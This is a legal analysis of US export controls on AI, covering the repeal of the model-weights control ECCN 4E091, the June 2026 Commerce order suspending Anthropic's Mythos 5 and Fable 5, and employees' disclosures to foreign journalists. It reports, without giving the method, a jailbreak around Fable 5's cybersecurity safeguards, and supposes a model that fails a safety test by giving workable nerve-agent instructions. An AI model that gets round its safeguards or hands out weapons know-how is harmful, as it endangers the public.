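A French contractor the company hired for three months would not have qualified. Showing them the weights would have required a licence, and License Exception AIA was a poor fit for a freelancer with no headquarters or data centre. The company could have avoided the problem by letting the contractor run the model without access to the weights files, since using a chatbot does not reveal its weights.

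Giving the weights to a French freelance journalist in Washington would have needed a licence, because a freelancer is nobody's permanent employee. If the journalist instead had a permanent staff job at a newspaper headquartered in Paris, the exemption, read literally, would have applied. It covered permanent regular employees of entities from the favoured countries, and its text did not require them to work for the company releasing the weights.

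That was probably a drafting accident. Section 734.20 is mainly about companies sharing technology with their own workforce, and a prosecutor would have argued that BIS meant the same here. A defendant could have replied that courts read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour. Both arguments are inference, and no court is likely to decide between them now that the entry is gone. Neither would have applied to weights sent to a reporter in Paris, because that was an ordinary export.

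### Why it mattered that weights were "technology"

BIS classified model weights under 4E091, where the "E" marks the list's technology group. It could have put them in group D, for software, and its own explanation described AI models as software programs. Classifying weights as technology made the control broader in one way and narrower in another.

The rule classified model weights as technology rather than software. This made it very hard for a defendant who gave weights to a foreign colleague in California to argue that they were closer to object code, which the deemed-export rule does not cover. The exemption for permanent regular employees also implied that BIS thought releasing weights could be a deemed export, since otherwise no exemption would have been needed.

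Listing weights as technology, in group E, also kept training methods outside the control. A neighbouring entry, 4E001, controls technology for developing or producing most of the equipment and software in the computer category. If weights had been listed as software, that entry would have covered the know-how for training them, unless BIS had written an exception. It does not cover know-how for producing other technology, so it did not apply to training methods for weights. BIS did not say whether it chose group E for this reason.

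The storage conditions did mention training methods. A company relying on License Exception AIA had to protect "proprietary techniques used for advanced AI training" at the same level as the weights, which could have meant storing them in a windowless building. The entry itself, however, allowed anyone to email a training method abroad, for example to Brazil.

Now that BIS has removed the entry, the argument over object code is available again. The regulations no longer settle the question, though a court would probably still take some account of how BIS classified model weights in 2025.

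### From the May 2025 announcement to the November 2026 repeal

| Date | Event | Effect on 4E091 |
|---|---|---|
| January 13, 2025 | The rule took effect | The entry joined the control list, but exporters did not yet have to comply |
| May 13, 2025 | Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it | The text did not change |
| May 15, 2025 | Compliance date | The licence requirement began to apply |
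| May 12, 2026 | GAO found that the rule remained legally in effect | None, though it confirmed the entry's status |
| November 19, 2026 | A new rule took effect | BIS removed the entry |

Commerce made the announcement in two versions of a press release. According to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a PDF dated May 12, 2025 said the department had "initiated" a rescission, while the web page of May 13 said it had "announced" one. Both said officials had told enforcement staff not to enforce the rule, which Commerce called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". Both also described the rule's requirements in the past tense, which helps explain why readers thought it had already been rescinded.

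The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the executive branch for Congress. Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked it whether Commerce should have submitted the announcement to Congress under the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that requires agencies to report new rules before they take effect. Commerce told GAO in January 2026 that it had only started to rescind the rule, which would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until the rescission was complete. GAO agreed that the planned rescission was not yet final, but held that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule and that Commerce should have submitted it. The weights provisions were still in the online edition of the regulations when GAO checked in April 2026.

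GAO's opinions do not bind the courts, but GAO and Commerce agreed that a press release had not repealed the regulation. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that companies had to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance.

The non-enforcement policy applied only to new requirements that the diffusion rule had introduced, including the weights control. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, BIS issued guidance on May 31, 2026 that a 2023 licence requirement for advanced chips going to Chinese-owned companies in other countries remained fully in force.

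Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS formally removed ECCN 4E091 and most of the diffusion rule in a rule published on November 19, 2026, with immediate effect. BIS kept some of the chip provisions. The removal was easy to miss because the new rule was mostly about remote access to chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), discussed Chinese companies' remote use of chips and did not mention model weights. Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026) gives the Federal Register citation.

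### Could someone still face prosecution for a transfer during the gap?

Suppose an engineer at an American AI company emailed covered weights to the friend in Berlin in March 2026, without a licence. The entry was in force and no exception applied, but Commerce had said publicly that it would not enforce the rule. Eight months later, BIS removed the entry. No court appears to have ruled on a case like this, so the engineer's liability has to be judged from general rules and older cases.

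The repeal does not by itself protect the engineer from prosecution for an earlier violation. In *United States v. Hark* (1944), the government charged beef sellers with exceeding a wartime price ceiling. The regulation was no longer in force by the time of the indictment, and the trial court dismissed the case. The Supreme Court reinstated it. Under an old common-law rule, the repeal of a statute ended prosecutions for earlier violations because the legislature had withdrawn the prohibition. The Court held that this reasoning did not apply when an agency revoked a regulation but the statute that authorized it remained. ECRA, the statute that authorizes the EAR, is still in force.

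*Hark* and an earlier export case, *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936), together make it likely that a court would reject a defence based only on the repeal. The engineer's lawyer could try to distinguish *Hark* on the ground that the government still wanted to control beef prices in 1944, whereas Commerce had rejected the weights control as a mistake. *Curtiss-Wright* weakens that argument. The Supreme Court let the prosecution go ahead against defendants charged with conspiring to sell machine guns to Bolivia during an arms embargo, even though President Roosevelt had since lifted the embargo entirely. The case is not a perfect match, because Roosevelt's order lifting the embargo expressly preserved liability for past violations.

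#### Savings clauses and time limits

A savings clause can preserve old liabilities after a law changes or protect transactions already under way. The clauses in these two rules protect transactions. The January 2025 rule let certain shipments already en route on May 15, 2025 be completed by June 16 under the earlier rules. Morrison Foerster describes a conditional 30-day clause in the November 2026 rule for shipments en route. Neither clause would cover an email sent in March 2026. If *Hark* applies, prosecutors do not need a savings clause to preserve the engineer's liability.

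ECRA sets no time limit of its own, so the general federal limit of five years applies to both criminal charges and civil penalties. The government would have until March 2031 to charge the engineer, or until November 2031 for a transfer on the last day of the gap. The next presidential term begins in January 2029, before either deadline, and a different administration could take another view of the case.

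In 2024 Congress extended the statute of limitations to ten years for violations of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main sanctions statute. The EAR also cite that Act as legal authority, so a prosecutor might claim the longer period. That argument would probably fail for the weights control, because BIS identified ECRA as the authority for the diffusion rule.

#### Relying on what officials said

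The engineer's best defence would be the announcement. Courts sometimes bar a prosecution if the government has led the defendant to believe that the conduct was legal. In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973), a company had discharged waste into a river. The statute prohibited this, but the Army Corps of Engineers had long interpreted it as covering only waste that obstructed shipping. The Supreme Court held that the company should have a chance to show that the official interpretation had misled it.

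Lower courts generally require the defendant to show that an official with authority over the subject said the conduct was lawful, and that the defendant actually and reasonably relied on that statement. Commerce had that authority, and it had described the rule's requirements as if they were no longer in force. GAO's finding that Commerce skipped a procedural step should not matter much, because the defence is meant to protect people when officials get the law wrong.

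But a promise not to enforce a law is different from a statement that the conduct is legal. Some federal courts rejected this defence when medical-marijuana growers relied on Justice Department statements about its enforcement priorities. The engineer's position is better than the growers', because the department had expressly warned in its 2009 memorandum that it was not legalising marijuana or providing a legal defence, whereas Commerce had announced that it would rescind an entire rule. But the engineer's position is still not secure. The promise also came from Commerce, while the Justice Department decides whether to bring criminal charges.

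A defendant must also have actually relied on the announcement. A company that read it, took legal advice and then moved its weights to a data centre in Warsaw would have a strong case. An engineer who secretly copied the weights without knowing of the announcement could hardly claim to have relied on it.

#### What prosecutors would have to prove

Even without that defence, the government would have to prove that the engineer acted willfully, and the announcement also makes that harder. Someone who followed export law closely enough to know about 4E091 would probably also have heard that Commerce had abandoned it, while someone who had heard of neither may not have known that the export was unlawful. The engineer may well have known that taking the weights was trade secret theft, but on Easterbrook's reasoning in *Pulungan* that would probably not be enough to prove willfulness.

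Sending weights abroad after May 12, 2026 could be easier to prosecute, because GAO's decision that the rule was still in effect was public from that date. Suppose that in June the company's export lawyer had sent the engineer the decision with a warning not to send any weights abroad, and the engineer had then sent them to a company in Shanghai under a false name. That would be about the strongest case the government could build. The engineer in the March example, who received no such warning, would be much harder to convict.

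Commerce could impose a civil penalty without proving any state of mind, but it would be punishing someone for breaking a rule that it had publicly promised not to enforce. The Constitution requires agencies to give fair notice of what they will penalise. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside broadcasting regulators' findings against two television networks because the regulators had changed their policy after the broadcasts. A penalty for a transfer between May 2025 and November 2026 would be vulnerable to a similar challenge, at least if the exporter had acted openly.

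The best-supported inference is that prosecution for a transfer during the gap remains legally possible but is very unlikely to succeed on the weights control alone. A prosecutor with evidence of secret copying would probably find trade secret charges easier to prove. This conclusion does not cover transfers to an embargoed country or to a recipient the government had barred, because the restrictions on those transfers did not depend on 4E091 and Commerce had not promised to ignore them.

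They still apply. Since November 19, 2026, an ordinary commercial model's weights have been classified as EAR99 again. But BIS can still restrict a particular model by sending its developer a letter, as it did in June 2026.

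## The June 2026 order to Anthropic: foreign employees and access to a model

In June 2026, Anthropic needed a Commerce Department licence to give its own foreign employees access to its two newest models. The requirement lasted 14 days for Claude Mythos 5 and 18 days for Claude Fable 5. It came from a private "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a particular company that certain exports now need a licence. Such a requirement applies at once, without a proposed rule or public comment. According to Just Security, Commerce had regularly sent these letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, and broader public restrictions often followed. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the Anthropic case as the first use of export controls on access to an AI model.

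### From the launch to the withdrawal

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on June 9. Fable 5 was a public version of Mythos with safeguards meant to block cybersecurity tasks, such as searching software for flaws. A person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

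At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for all customers worldwide that evening.

The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, that could help make a cyberweapon work. The partner was reportedly Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Sacks said that the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said it amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.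 It said those flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

On June 26, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to share Mythos 5 with its own foreign employees, or with a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The restrictions on Fable 5 did not change.

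Lutnick withdrew the rest of the requirement on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the jailbreak in more than 99 percent of cases, and a Commerce Department testing centre had called the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". That assessment is little evidence of how dangerous the original gap was. Lutnick's letter listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to impose the requirement again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic announced that it would begin restoring access the next day.

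### What the letter required for foreign employees

The June 12 letter required a licence before Anthropic could export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, News Times, 2026, reprinting Bloomberg). The requirement expressly included deemed exports, so it applied to a Canadian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco. It also included deemed reexports (releases in one foreign country to a citizen of another), so it applied to an Indian engineer in London. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply.

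The letter to Anthropic used the EAR term "foreign person", which excludes permanent residents, so the company needed no licence for a green card holder in its California office. Anthropic's public statement said that the order covered "any foreign national", including its own employees, which many people would take to include a Chinese citizen with a green card.

| Period in 2026 | Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign employees | Fable 5 for Anthropic's foreign employees |
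|---|---|---|
| June 9 until the letter on June 12 | No licence needed | No licence needed |
| June 12 to June 26 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| June 26 to June 30 | No licence needed | Licence needed |
| After the withdrawal on June 30 | No licence needed | No licence needed |

In the last days of June, the Canadian engineer could again work with Mythos 5 but still could not use Fable 5, the version with extra safeguards. Rozenshtein had warned that excluding foreign staff could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. The June 26 exemption lifted the exclusion only for Mythos 5, although the jailbreak was in Fable 5.

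### The two legal grounds

Mayer Brown identifies two grounds in the letter. One is section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS tell a person that specific exports need a licence because of an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. This power covers any item subject to the EAR, so it didn't matter that neither model was on the control list.

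The order fits the rule poorly. The rule concerns certain countries' military intelligence services and refers to "specific" exports, while the order requires a licence for every foreign person in every country. Mayer Brown calls this worldwide use of the grounds unprecedented, though it accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. Commerce could argue that diversion can start anywhere, since a customer in Toronto could resell access to a Russian agency. But it is particularly hard to see what risk of diversion a long-serving Canadian employee in San Francisco posed that an American colleague did not.

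Lutnick also cited 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), the part of ECRA that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The statute gives an "is informed" letter as an example of an interim control, which supports Commerce's position. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

But section 4817 applies to technologies the government has identified through an interagency process with public comment. On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed that process. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they also asked what evidence supported the military-intelligence finding and whether Commerce had tested competing models against the same standard. They wanted answers by June 26, but Commerce does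 not appear to have answered publicly. Commerce could cite its 2018 request for comments on AI as a possible emerging technology, but comments on a whole field are weak support for a finding about two models that Anthropic had released three days earlier.

Both grounds, even if sound, allow Commerce to control only exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, so Commerce still had to show that Anthropic would be exporting something. The possible exports are the weights, the models' outputs and access to the running models.

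### The weights

Rozenshtein considers the weights the best fit for export control, because they are the technology itself. But a customer who uses a model over the internet never receives its weights, so a control on weights alone would have had almost no effect on Fable 5's users. It would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, and only those whose work let them inspect or copy the weights.

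The government's earlier control on weights, ECCN 4E091, was still in the regulations that June, though Commerce was not enforcing it. Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review essay both treated it as already rescinded. If Anthropic had used enough computing power to train the two models, ECCN 4E091 covered their weights. But it exempted deemed exports to a US company's permanent regular employees, so Anthropic could have shown the weights to most of its foreign staff in California without a licence. The letter had no such exemption until June 26, and then only for Mythos 5.

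Anthropic could not have relied on the 4E091 exemption to ignore the letter, because an exemption from one licence requirement does not remove another. Still, Commerce had studied the problem of foreign staff in 2025 and decided that a licence for each of them was unnecessary, even for the most powerful closed models, but seventeen months later it required those licences immediately.

It is also uncertain whether the letter covered only the weights, because it named the "models" without defining the term. The EAR's definition of technology lists "models", but Mayer Brown points out that the word has been in the definition since at least 1996, so it presumably meant the kind of model an engineer builds or draws.

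Suppose an American researcher at Anthropic had explained Fable 5's training method to a Canadian colleague on June 15. This would have released technology about the model. It is debatable whether it would also have been an export "of the model", so a careful lawyer would have told the researcher to wait. The better reading is that it would not have been, because nobody can run Fable 5 from a description of how Anthropic trained it.

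### The outputs

Rozenshtein also suggests that some of the models' answers could be exports. Some software for cyberattacks is subject to the EAR. If a user in Berlin asks how to build such software and the model gives a working method, the answer itself may count as technology under the EAR.

This theory avoids the hardest question about access, because the user clearly receives the answer. It would also apply to people who never have access to the weights. An Anthropic employee who pasted an answer containing controlled technology into a chat with a foreign colleague would be releasing that technology, just as if they had written the answer themselves. But most answers would not contain any. A recipe or a contract summary includes nothing on the control list, and even in cybersecurity, the list's controls on technology for intrusion software exclude disclosing a flaw to the people responsible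 for fixing it.

The Harvard Law Review essay objects that the letter did not take this approach. Lutnick restricted the models, not particular kinds of answer, and did not identify any controlled item that the answers would help someone build. Commerce might reply that nobody can separate the dangerous answers in advance, so it had to restrict the whole model. Rozenshtein thinks a blanket ban would need a preventive justification like this, which depends on whether Anthropic's filters worked. The reply is legally weak because BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and an answer nobody has requested is only potential technology.

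### Access to the running model

Commerce's order to Anthropic depended most on treating access itself as an export. According to Mayer Brown, BIS had consistently taken the opposite view of cloud software in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Those opinions were still on its website at the end of June 2026. Under that view, as the law firm Wiley summarises it in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a company that let people abroad use software on its American server was not exporting the software, as long as they could not download it and did not receive code, a licence key or controlled technology.

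An ordinary Fable 5 user fits that description well. The user types a question and gets an answer, but never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that what crosses the border is "access to capability rather than possession of technology". But the older opinions assume that the user receives no controlled technology, so they do not protect an answer that contains it.

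The Harvard Law Review essay predicts that Commerce will rely on distillation, which means training a new model on many of an existing model's answers. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese companies do this to its models. If enough questions can extract much of what makes a model valuable, giving someone access might amount to releasing it slowly. The essay responds that engineers can sometimes work backwards from object code to source code, yet the EAR do not treat giving object code to a foreign person in the United States as a deemed export. It argues that a difficult and incomplete method of extraction should not turn access to a model into a release either.

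The comparison is persuasive for someone who asks a few questions a day, but less so for a company that uses thousands of false accounts to copy a model, because that company is extracting something. However, Commerce could have restricted that conduct without restricting everyone's access.

The essay also suggests Anthropic could argue that a widely disseminated model is published and so outside the EAR. That defence is hard to combine with the main one, because if using Fable 5 does not reveal its technology to one person, letting millions of people use it does not publish that technology.

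#### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would let Commerce control foreign persons' remote use of items subject to the EAR. Officials would have to determine that the use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy (Baker McKenzie, 2026). The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026 (Chemical Facility Security News, *HR 2683 Passes in House*, 2026).

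The US Senate's version, the *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), went to the Banking Committee in December 2025. *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), published by the advocacy group FDD Action on June 25, was still urging Congress to pass the legislation. The legislation does not appear to have become law by early December 2026.

Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both treat the bill as evidence that Commerce lacks this power today. Its Senate sponsors said something similar in Office of Senator McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), writing that ECRA "does not explicitly address remote access". But legislators also pass bills to remove doubt, and courts are wary of using an unenacted bill to interpret an older statute. The advisory opinions are better evidence because they show how BIS understood its own rules for years.

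Access alone is therefore probably not an export under current law. Commerce had a reasonable basis for controlling the weights and perhaps some outputs, but that does not explain why a Canadian lawyer could not use Fable 5 to edit a letter.

### The Legion lawsuit and later rules

On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose, sued the government over the order in the federal district court in Washington (*Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225). The company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and had built its platform on Fable 5. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the company asked the court to vacate the order and planned to seek a preliminary injunction. Anthropic was not a party to the suit.

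Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under ECRA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Legion also argued that the models' output is "informational material", which the main sanctions statute, IEEPA, protects from government controls. The Harvard Law Review essay treats that protection as a limit on sanctions but not on the EAR. The essay seems to understate Legion's case, since ECRA bars Commerce from controlling items that IEEPA exempts. But the Treasury's sanctions rules protect only material that already exists, and a model generates its answers on request, which is a harder problem for Legion.

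No ruling or dismissal appears to be public as of early December 2026. Lutnick withdrew the restrictions a week after Legion sued, which probably left the court with little to decide. Legion could reply that the dispute isn't over because Lutnick expressly reserved the option to reimpose the restrictions. It would also have to overcome ECRA's exemption from ordinary judicial review, most likely by arguing that Commerce had acted entirely outside its authority or violated the Constitution.

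No similar letter about another model appears to have followed. The same month, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of approved customers, at the government's request and not under an export order. An executive order of June 2 had disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models.

In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulated remote access to advanced chips. Under *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to send these chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS attached the licence requirement to the chips and did not declare that using them remotely is an export. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the earlier position on cloud services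 without fully overturning it. An employee who gives a foreign customer access to a chatbot can still rely on that position unless BIS sends the company another letter.

### Whom the letter binds

Lutnick addressed the June 12 letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and wrote that "you" must apply for a licence. The letter named no other employee. Section 744.22(b) lets BIS impose a licence requirement either by notifying particular persons or by publishing a rule for everyone. Commerce notified Anthropic, so the requirement applied directly to the company.

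That does not protect the company's employees. Under section 764.2 of the EAR, a person violates the rules by causing, aiding, permitting or approving an act that an order forbids. Suppose an American engineer at Anthropic had given a Canadian colleague access to Fable 5's weights on June 20 so that they could work on the jailbreak together. If the letter was valid, Anthropic would have made an unlicensed export, and the engineer would have caused it. A manager who approved the access would also be exposed to liability, as would an executive who told staff to ignore the letter.

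The Canadian engineer could be liable too. Section 764.2 separately prohibits anyone from using, storing or transferring an item with knowledge that a violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with it, so the foreign recipient of an illegal export can also be a violator. If the two engineers had agreed on the plan, they could also face a conspiracy charge.

If the American had only let the Canadian type questions into Fable 5, the case would be much weaker. The American could be liable for aiding a violation only if one occurred, and access to a running model is probably not an export. The engineers could defend themselves by challenging Commerce's theory, but breaking the order to test it would be risky.

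People might also have tried to work around the order. Suppose the Canadian dictated questions and the American typed them in and read out the answers. The Canadian would not be using the model directly, and most of the answers would contain no controlled technology. But section 764.2 also forbids acting with intent to evade the EAR or an order under them, so a prosecutor could call this arrangement evasion, though only if access to the model is an export.

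#### An employee acting against the company

The letter applies less clearly to a leaker. Suppose an American engineer had secretly copied Fable 5's weights on June 14 and sent them to a friend in Berlin. The engineer would have been the exporter and would not have been acting for Anthropic, but BIS had not informed the engineer of the letter's requirements.

The prosecution could argue that the letter attached a licence requirement to the two models, so anyone who knew of the letter had to obey it. The ban on causing a prohibited act would support that argument, because it isn't limited to people acting for their employer. The defence would reply that the regulation is about notifying persons, and that the engineer could hardly aid a violation that Anthropic never committed. BIS orders that bar a company from exporting typically also cover employees and agents acting on the company's behalf,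 but a thief is not acting on its behalf.

The defence has the stronger argument here, though no court appears to have decided the question. If Commerce wants to bind everyone who might hold a model, it can publish a control. Mayer Brown suggests a temporary category on Commerce's list, 0Y521, which BIS can use for items it has not yet classified. An entry there would apply equally to the leaker and the company.

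The engineer would still be in serious trouble. Trade secret law does not depend on the letter, and a published restriction would apply if the friend were in an embargoed country or worked for someone the government had barred. The weights might also have needed a licence under 4E091, though the engineer could raise any defences available while Commerce was not enforcing it.

### Proving knowledge of an unpublished order

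To convict the employee of a crime, a prosecutor must prove that they acted willfully, which under the *Roth* test means knowing that the export was unlawful. A prosecutor can at least show that a defendant could have looked up a published regulation, but nobody could look up the letter on the evening of June 12.

Here the problem would have lasted only a few hours for most staff. Anthropic announced the order that night and mentioned its foreign employees. An engineer who read the announcement and then gave a Canadian colleague the weights would have known the government had forbidden it, even without seeing the letter or hearing of section 744.22. Internal emails, blocked accounts and instructions from the company's lawyers would be further evidence. An engineer who had been on a flight since that afternoon and shared a file before reading any messages would have a good defence.

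It would be harder to prove that an employee knew of a legal duty if the company kept its letter secret. BIS sends these letters confidentially, and a company may tell only a few lawyers and managers, so other staff might see only an unexplained change in their permissions. Someone who got around the change might know that they were breaking company policy without knowing of any legal duty, but a prosecutor would look for signs that they had guessed the reason and avoided asking.

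Differences between the letter and the company's summary can also matter. Suppose an Anthropic employee believed from the public statement that the ban covered every noncitizen, and secretly shared the weights with a colleague who had a green card. The employee would have intended to break the order but would not have broken it, because the colleague was not a foreign person. Pulungan similarly tried to evade an embargo that had already ended.

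The Freedom of Information Act requires an agency to publish its generally applicable rules in the Federal Register. The agency may not penalise a person under a rule it failed to publish unless that person had actual and timely notice of its terms. ECRA exempts Commerce from many procedural requirements but not from this one. Commerce would say that a letter to a single company is not a generally applicable rule. That argument would help Commerce enforce the letter against Anthropic, which received it, but would make it harder to claim that the letter also bound people outside the company, because a letter that bound everyone who handled the models would begin to look like a rule that Commerce should have published.

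The government would struggle to justify even civil penalties, which require no proof of knowledge, against an employee who could not have learned of the order. The employee's best evidence would be the published text of 4E091, which exempted regular foreign staff while the unpublished letter did not.

Lutnick's withdrawal of the order on June 30 probably did not erase violations from the previous 18 days, for the same reasons that the repeal of 4E091 would not. Under the general five-year statute of limitations, the government could bring a case until June 2031.

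### Giving the letter to the press

Reuters reported on June 15 that it had seen a copy of Lutnick's letter. The Harvard Law Review essay says that Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. Axios, Bloomberg and the Washington Examiner also obtained the June 26 letter. None of them revealed who had provided the copies, which could have come from either the government or Anthropic. No one appears to have been prosecuted over these leaks.

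Giving the June 12 letter to a journalist was probably not an export offence, even if the journalist was foreign. The letter required Anthropic to apply for a licence and cited the legal authority for the demand. Nobody could use that information to develop, produce or run a model, so it is not technology under the EAR, even though it concerns a controlled item.

If officials had attached a working jailbreak and the exploit code it produced, the attachment might contain controlled technology, and sending it to a reporter in London could require a licence. By contrast, the list of approved organisations attached to the June 26 letter may be commercially sensitive, but it contains no information about how to build or use anything.

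ECRA also does not appear to make it a crime for a company's employee to reveal that BIS has sent a letter. Its confidentiality provision covers what the government may release about licence applications and similar records, so a federal official who leaked the letter could face rules that do not apply to a company engineer. Classified letters would be a separate matter, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that Lutnick's letters were classified.

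An Anthropic employee who leaked the letter could still have lost their job or faced a claim for breach of a confidentiality agreement. The leak would also have made the order easier to enforce. From June 16, anyone who followed the news could learn what Commerce had required, so it became much harder for an employee to claim not to have known.

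## Telling a foreign journalist: six disclosures tested against the law

An employee of an American AI company who tells a journalist what is happening at work, without an export licence, may break export law. That depends mostly on how much technical detail the employee shares, and then on who the journalist is.

Three journalists are interested. One is a British citizen in London. Another holds only Iranian citizenship and is in Washington on a visa, reporting for an American outlet. The third is an American in the New York bureau of a foreign newspaper.

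The table gives the likely answers under the rules in force in early December 2026. It assumes that the material is unclassified, that BIS has not sent the company an "is informed" letter about the model, and that whatever the American receives stays in the United States.

| Disclosure | Likely classification | British reporter in London | Iranian reporter in Washington | American reporter in New York | Main defence |
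|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Managers ignored a failed safety test | Not controlled | No licence | No licence | No licence | Nobody could build or run a model from it |
| 2. Architecture and training method of an unreleased model | EAR99 technology | No licence | Probably no licence, unless it is meant for Iran | Not an export | It is on no control list |
| 3. The model's weights | EAR99, probably as technology | No licence | Probably no licence, unless they are meant for Iran | Not an export | Commerce has taken weights off its list |
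| 4. How to exploit an unpatched software flaw | ECCN 4E001.c | Usually no licence, because of an exception | Licence needed | Not an export | The exception in London, intent to publish in Washington |
| 5. How an unpublished attack on encryption works | ECCN 5E002 | Licence probably needed | Licence needed | Not an export | Intent to publish |
| 6. Detailed performance data for a military targeting model | ITAR technical data | Licence needed | Licence needed, and almost impossible to get | Not an export | The facts are too general to be technical data |

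### The failed safety test

The employee says that a model failed a safety test and that managers saw the result but launched the model anyway. This information is not "technology" under export law, so the employee can tell the Iranian reporter as freely as the American one.

Attachments can change the answer. Suppose the test checked whether the model would help someone make a nerve agent, and the model failed by giving workable instructions. The transcript may then contain controlled know-how about chemical weapons, even though the story is about managers. The employee could give the journalist the score, the date and the managers' emails, but withhold the transcript.

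### The unreleased model and its weights

An account of the model's architecture and training method is technology, but it is on no control list, so the employee can give it to the British reporter without a licence. The same has been true of the weights since Commerce removed its control on them in November 2026, so emailing them to a newspaper in London is probably lawful under the EAR. It could still be trade secret theft, which does not depend on the recipient's nationality.

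If BIS had sent the company a letter like the one Anthropic received in June, sharing the weights with either foreign reporter could need a licence, but the employee could argue that the letter bound only the company.

Iran is under an embargo, but for conversations inside the United States the EAR generally require a licence only for technology on Commerce's list. The Treasury Department's separate sanctions on Iran also forbid releasing unlisted technology if the person sharing it knows, or has reason to know, that it is meant for Iran. An Iranian citizen writing from Washington for an American website is unlikely to raise that problem, but a correspondent who sends all her notes to an editor in Tehran does. Treasury guidance on dealings between publishers and sanctioned countries helps to explain how American newspapers could print opinion pieces by Iran's foreign minister, according to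 SanctionLaw's *OFAC Issues Guidance on Publishing Activities*. The guidance would be a poor basis for sending an AI company's training methods to Iran.

If the Iranian reporter has a green card or has received asylum, none of the six disclosures to her in Washington is a deemed export. If she became a British citizen after leaving Iran, only the ITAR still treat her as Iranian. A source who guesses wrongly about her immigration status or citizenship risks a civil penalty.

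### The unpatched software flaw

In the fourth case, the model has found a flaw in a widely used program, and the program's maker has not fixed it. The employee can tell any reporter that the flaw exists, or that the AI company kept quiet about it for months, but the law treats explaining how to exploit it differently.

ECCN 4E001.c covers technology for developing "intrusion software", which is roughly software that gets past a device's defences to take or change data, or to run somebody else's instructions. According to BIS's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022), unpublished specialist information about exploits is covered if it is technology for developing such software. Finished exploits usually are not covered, because BIS classes machine-executable exploits as EAR99, though military ones may come under the ITAR. The employee could therefore usually give the London reporter a working exploit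 without a licence, but might need authorisation to explain how to write another.

Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls* notes that items under this entry need a licence for every destination except Canada, unless an exception applies. For the British reporter, License Exception ACE (for "Authorized Cybersecurity Exports") usually applies, because it allows exports to private recipients in most countries, including the United Kingdom. The employee can't use it if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the material on a system without its owner's permission. It would therefore not apply if, for example, they knew the reporter planned to demonstrate the flaw on a stranger's account.

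ACE is not available for Iran, even for a deemed export, so the employee needs a licence to give the same explanation to the Iranian reporter in Washington. A disclosure to a reporter in Beijing would be treated similarly, because BIS allows the exception for private recipients in China only for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response.

#### The exclusion for vulnerability disclosure

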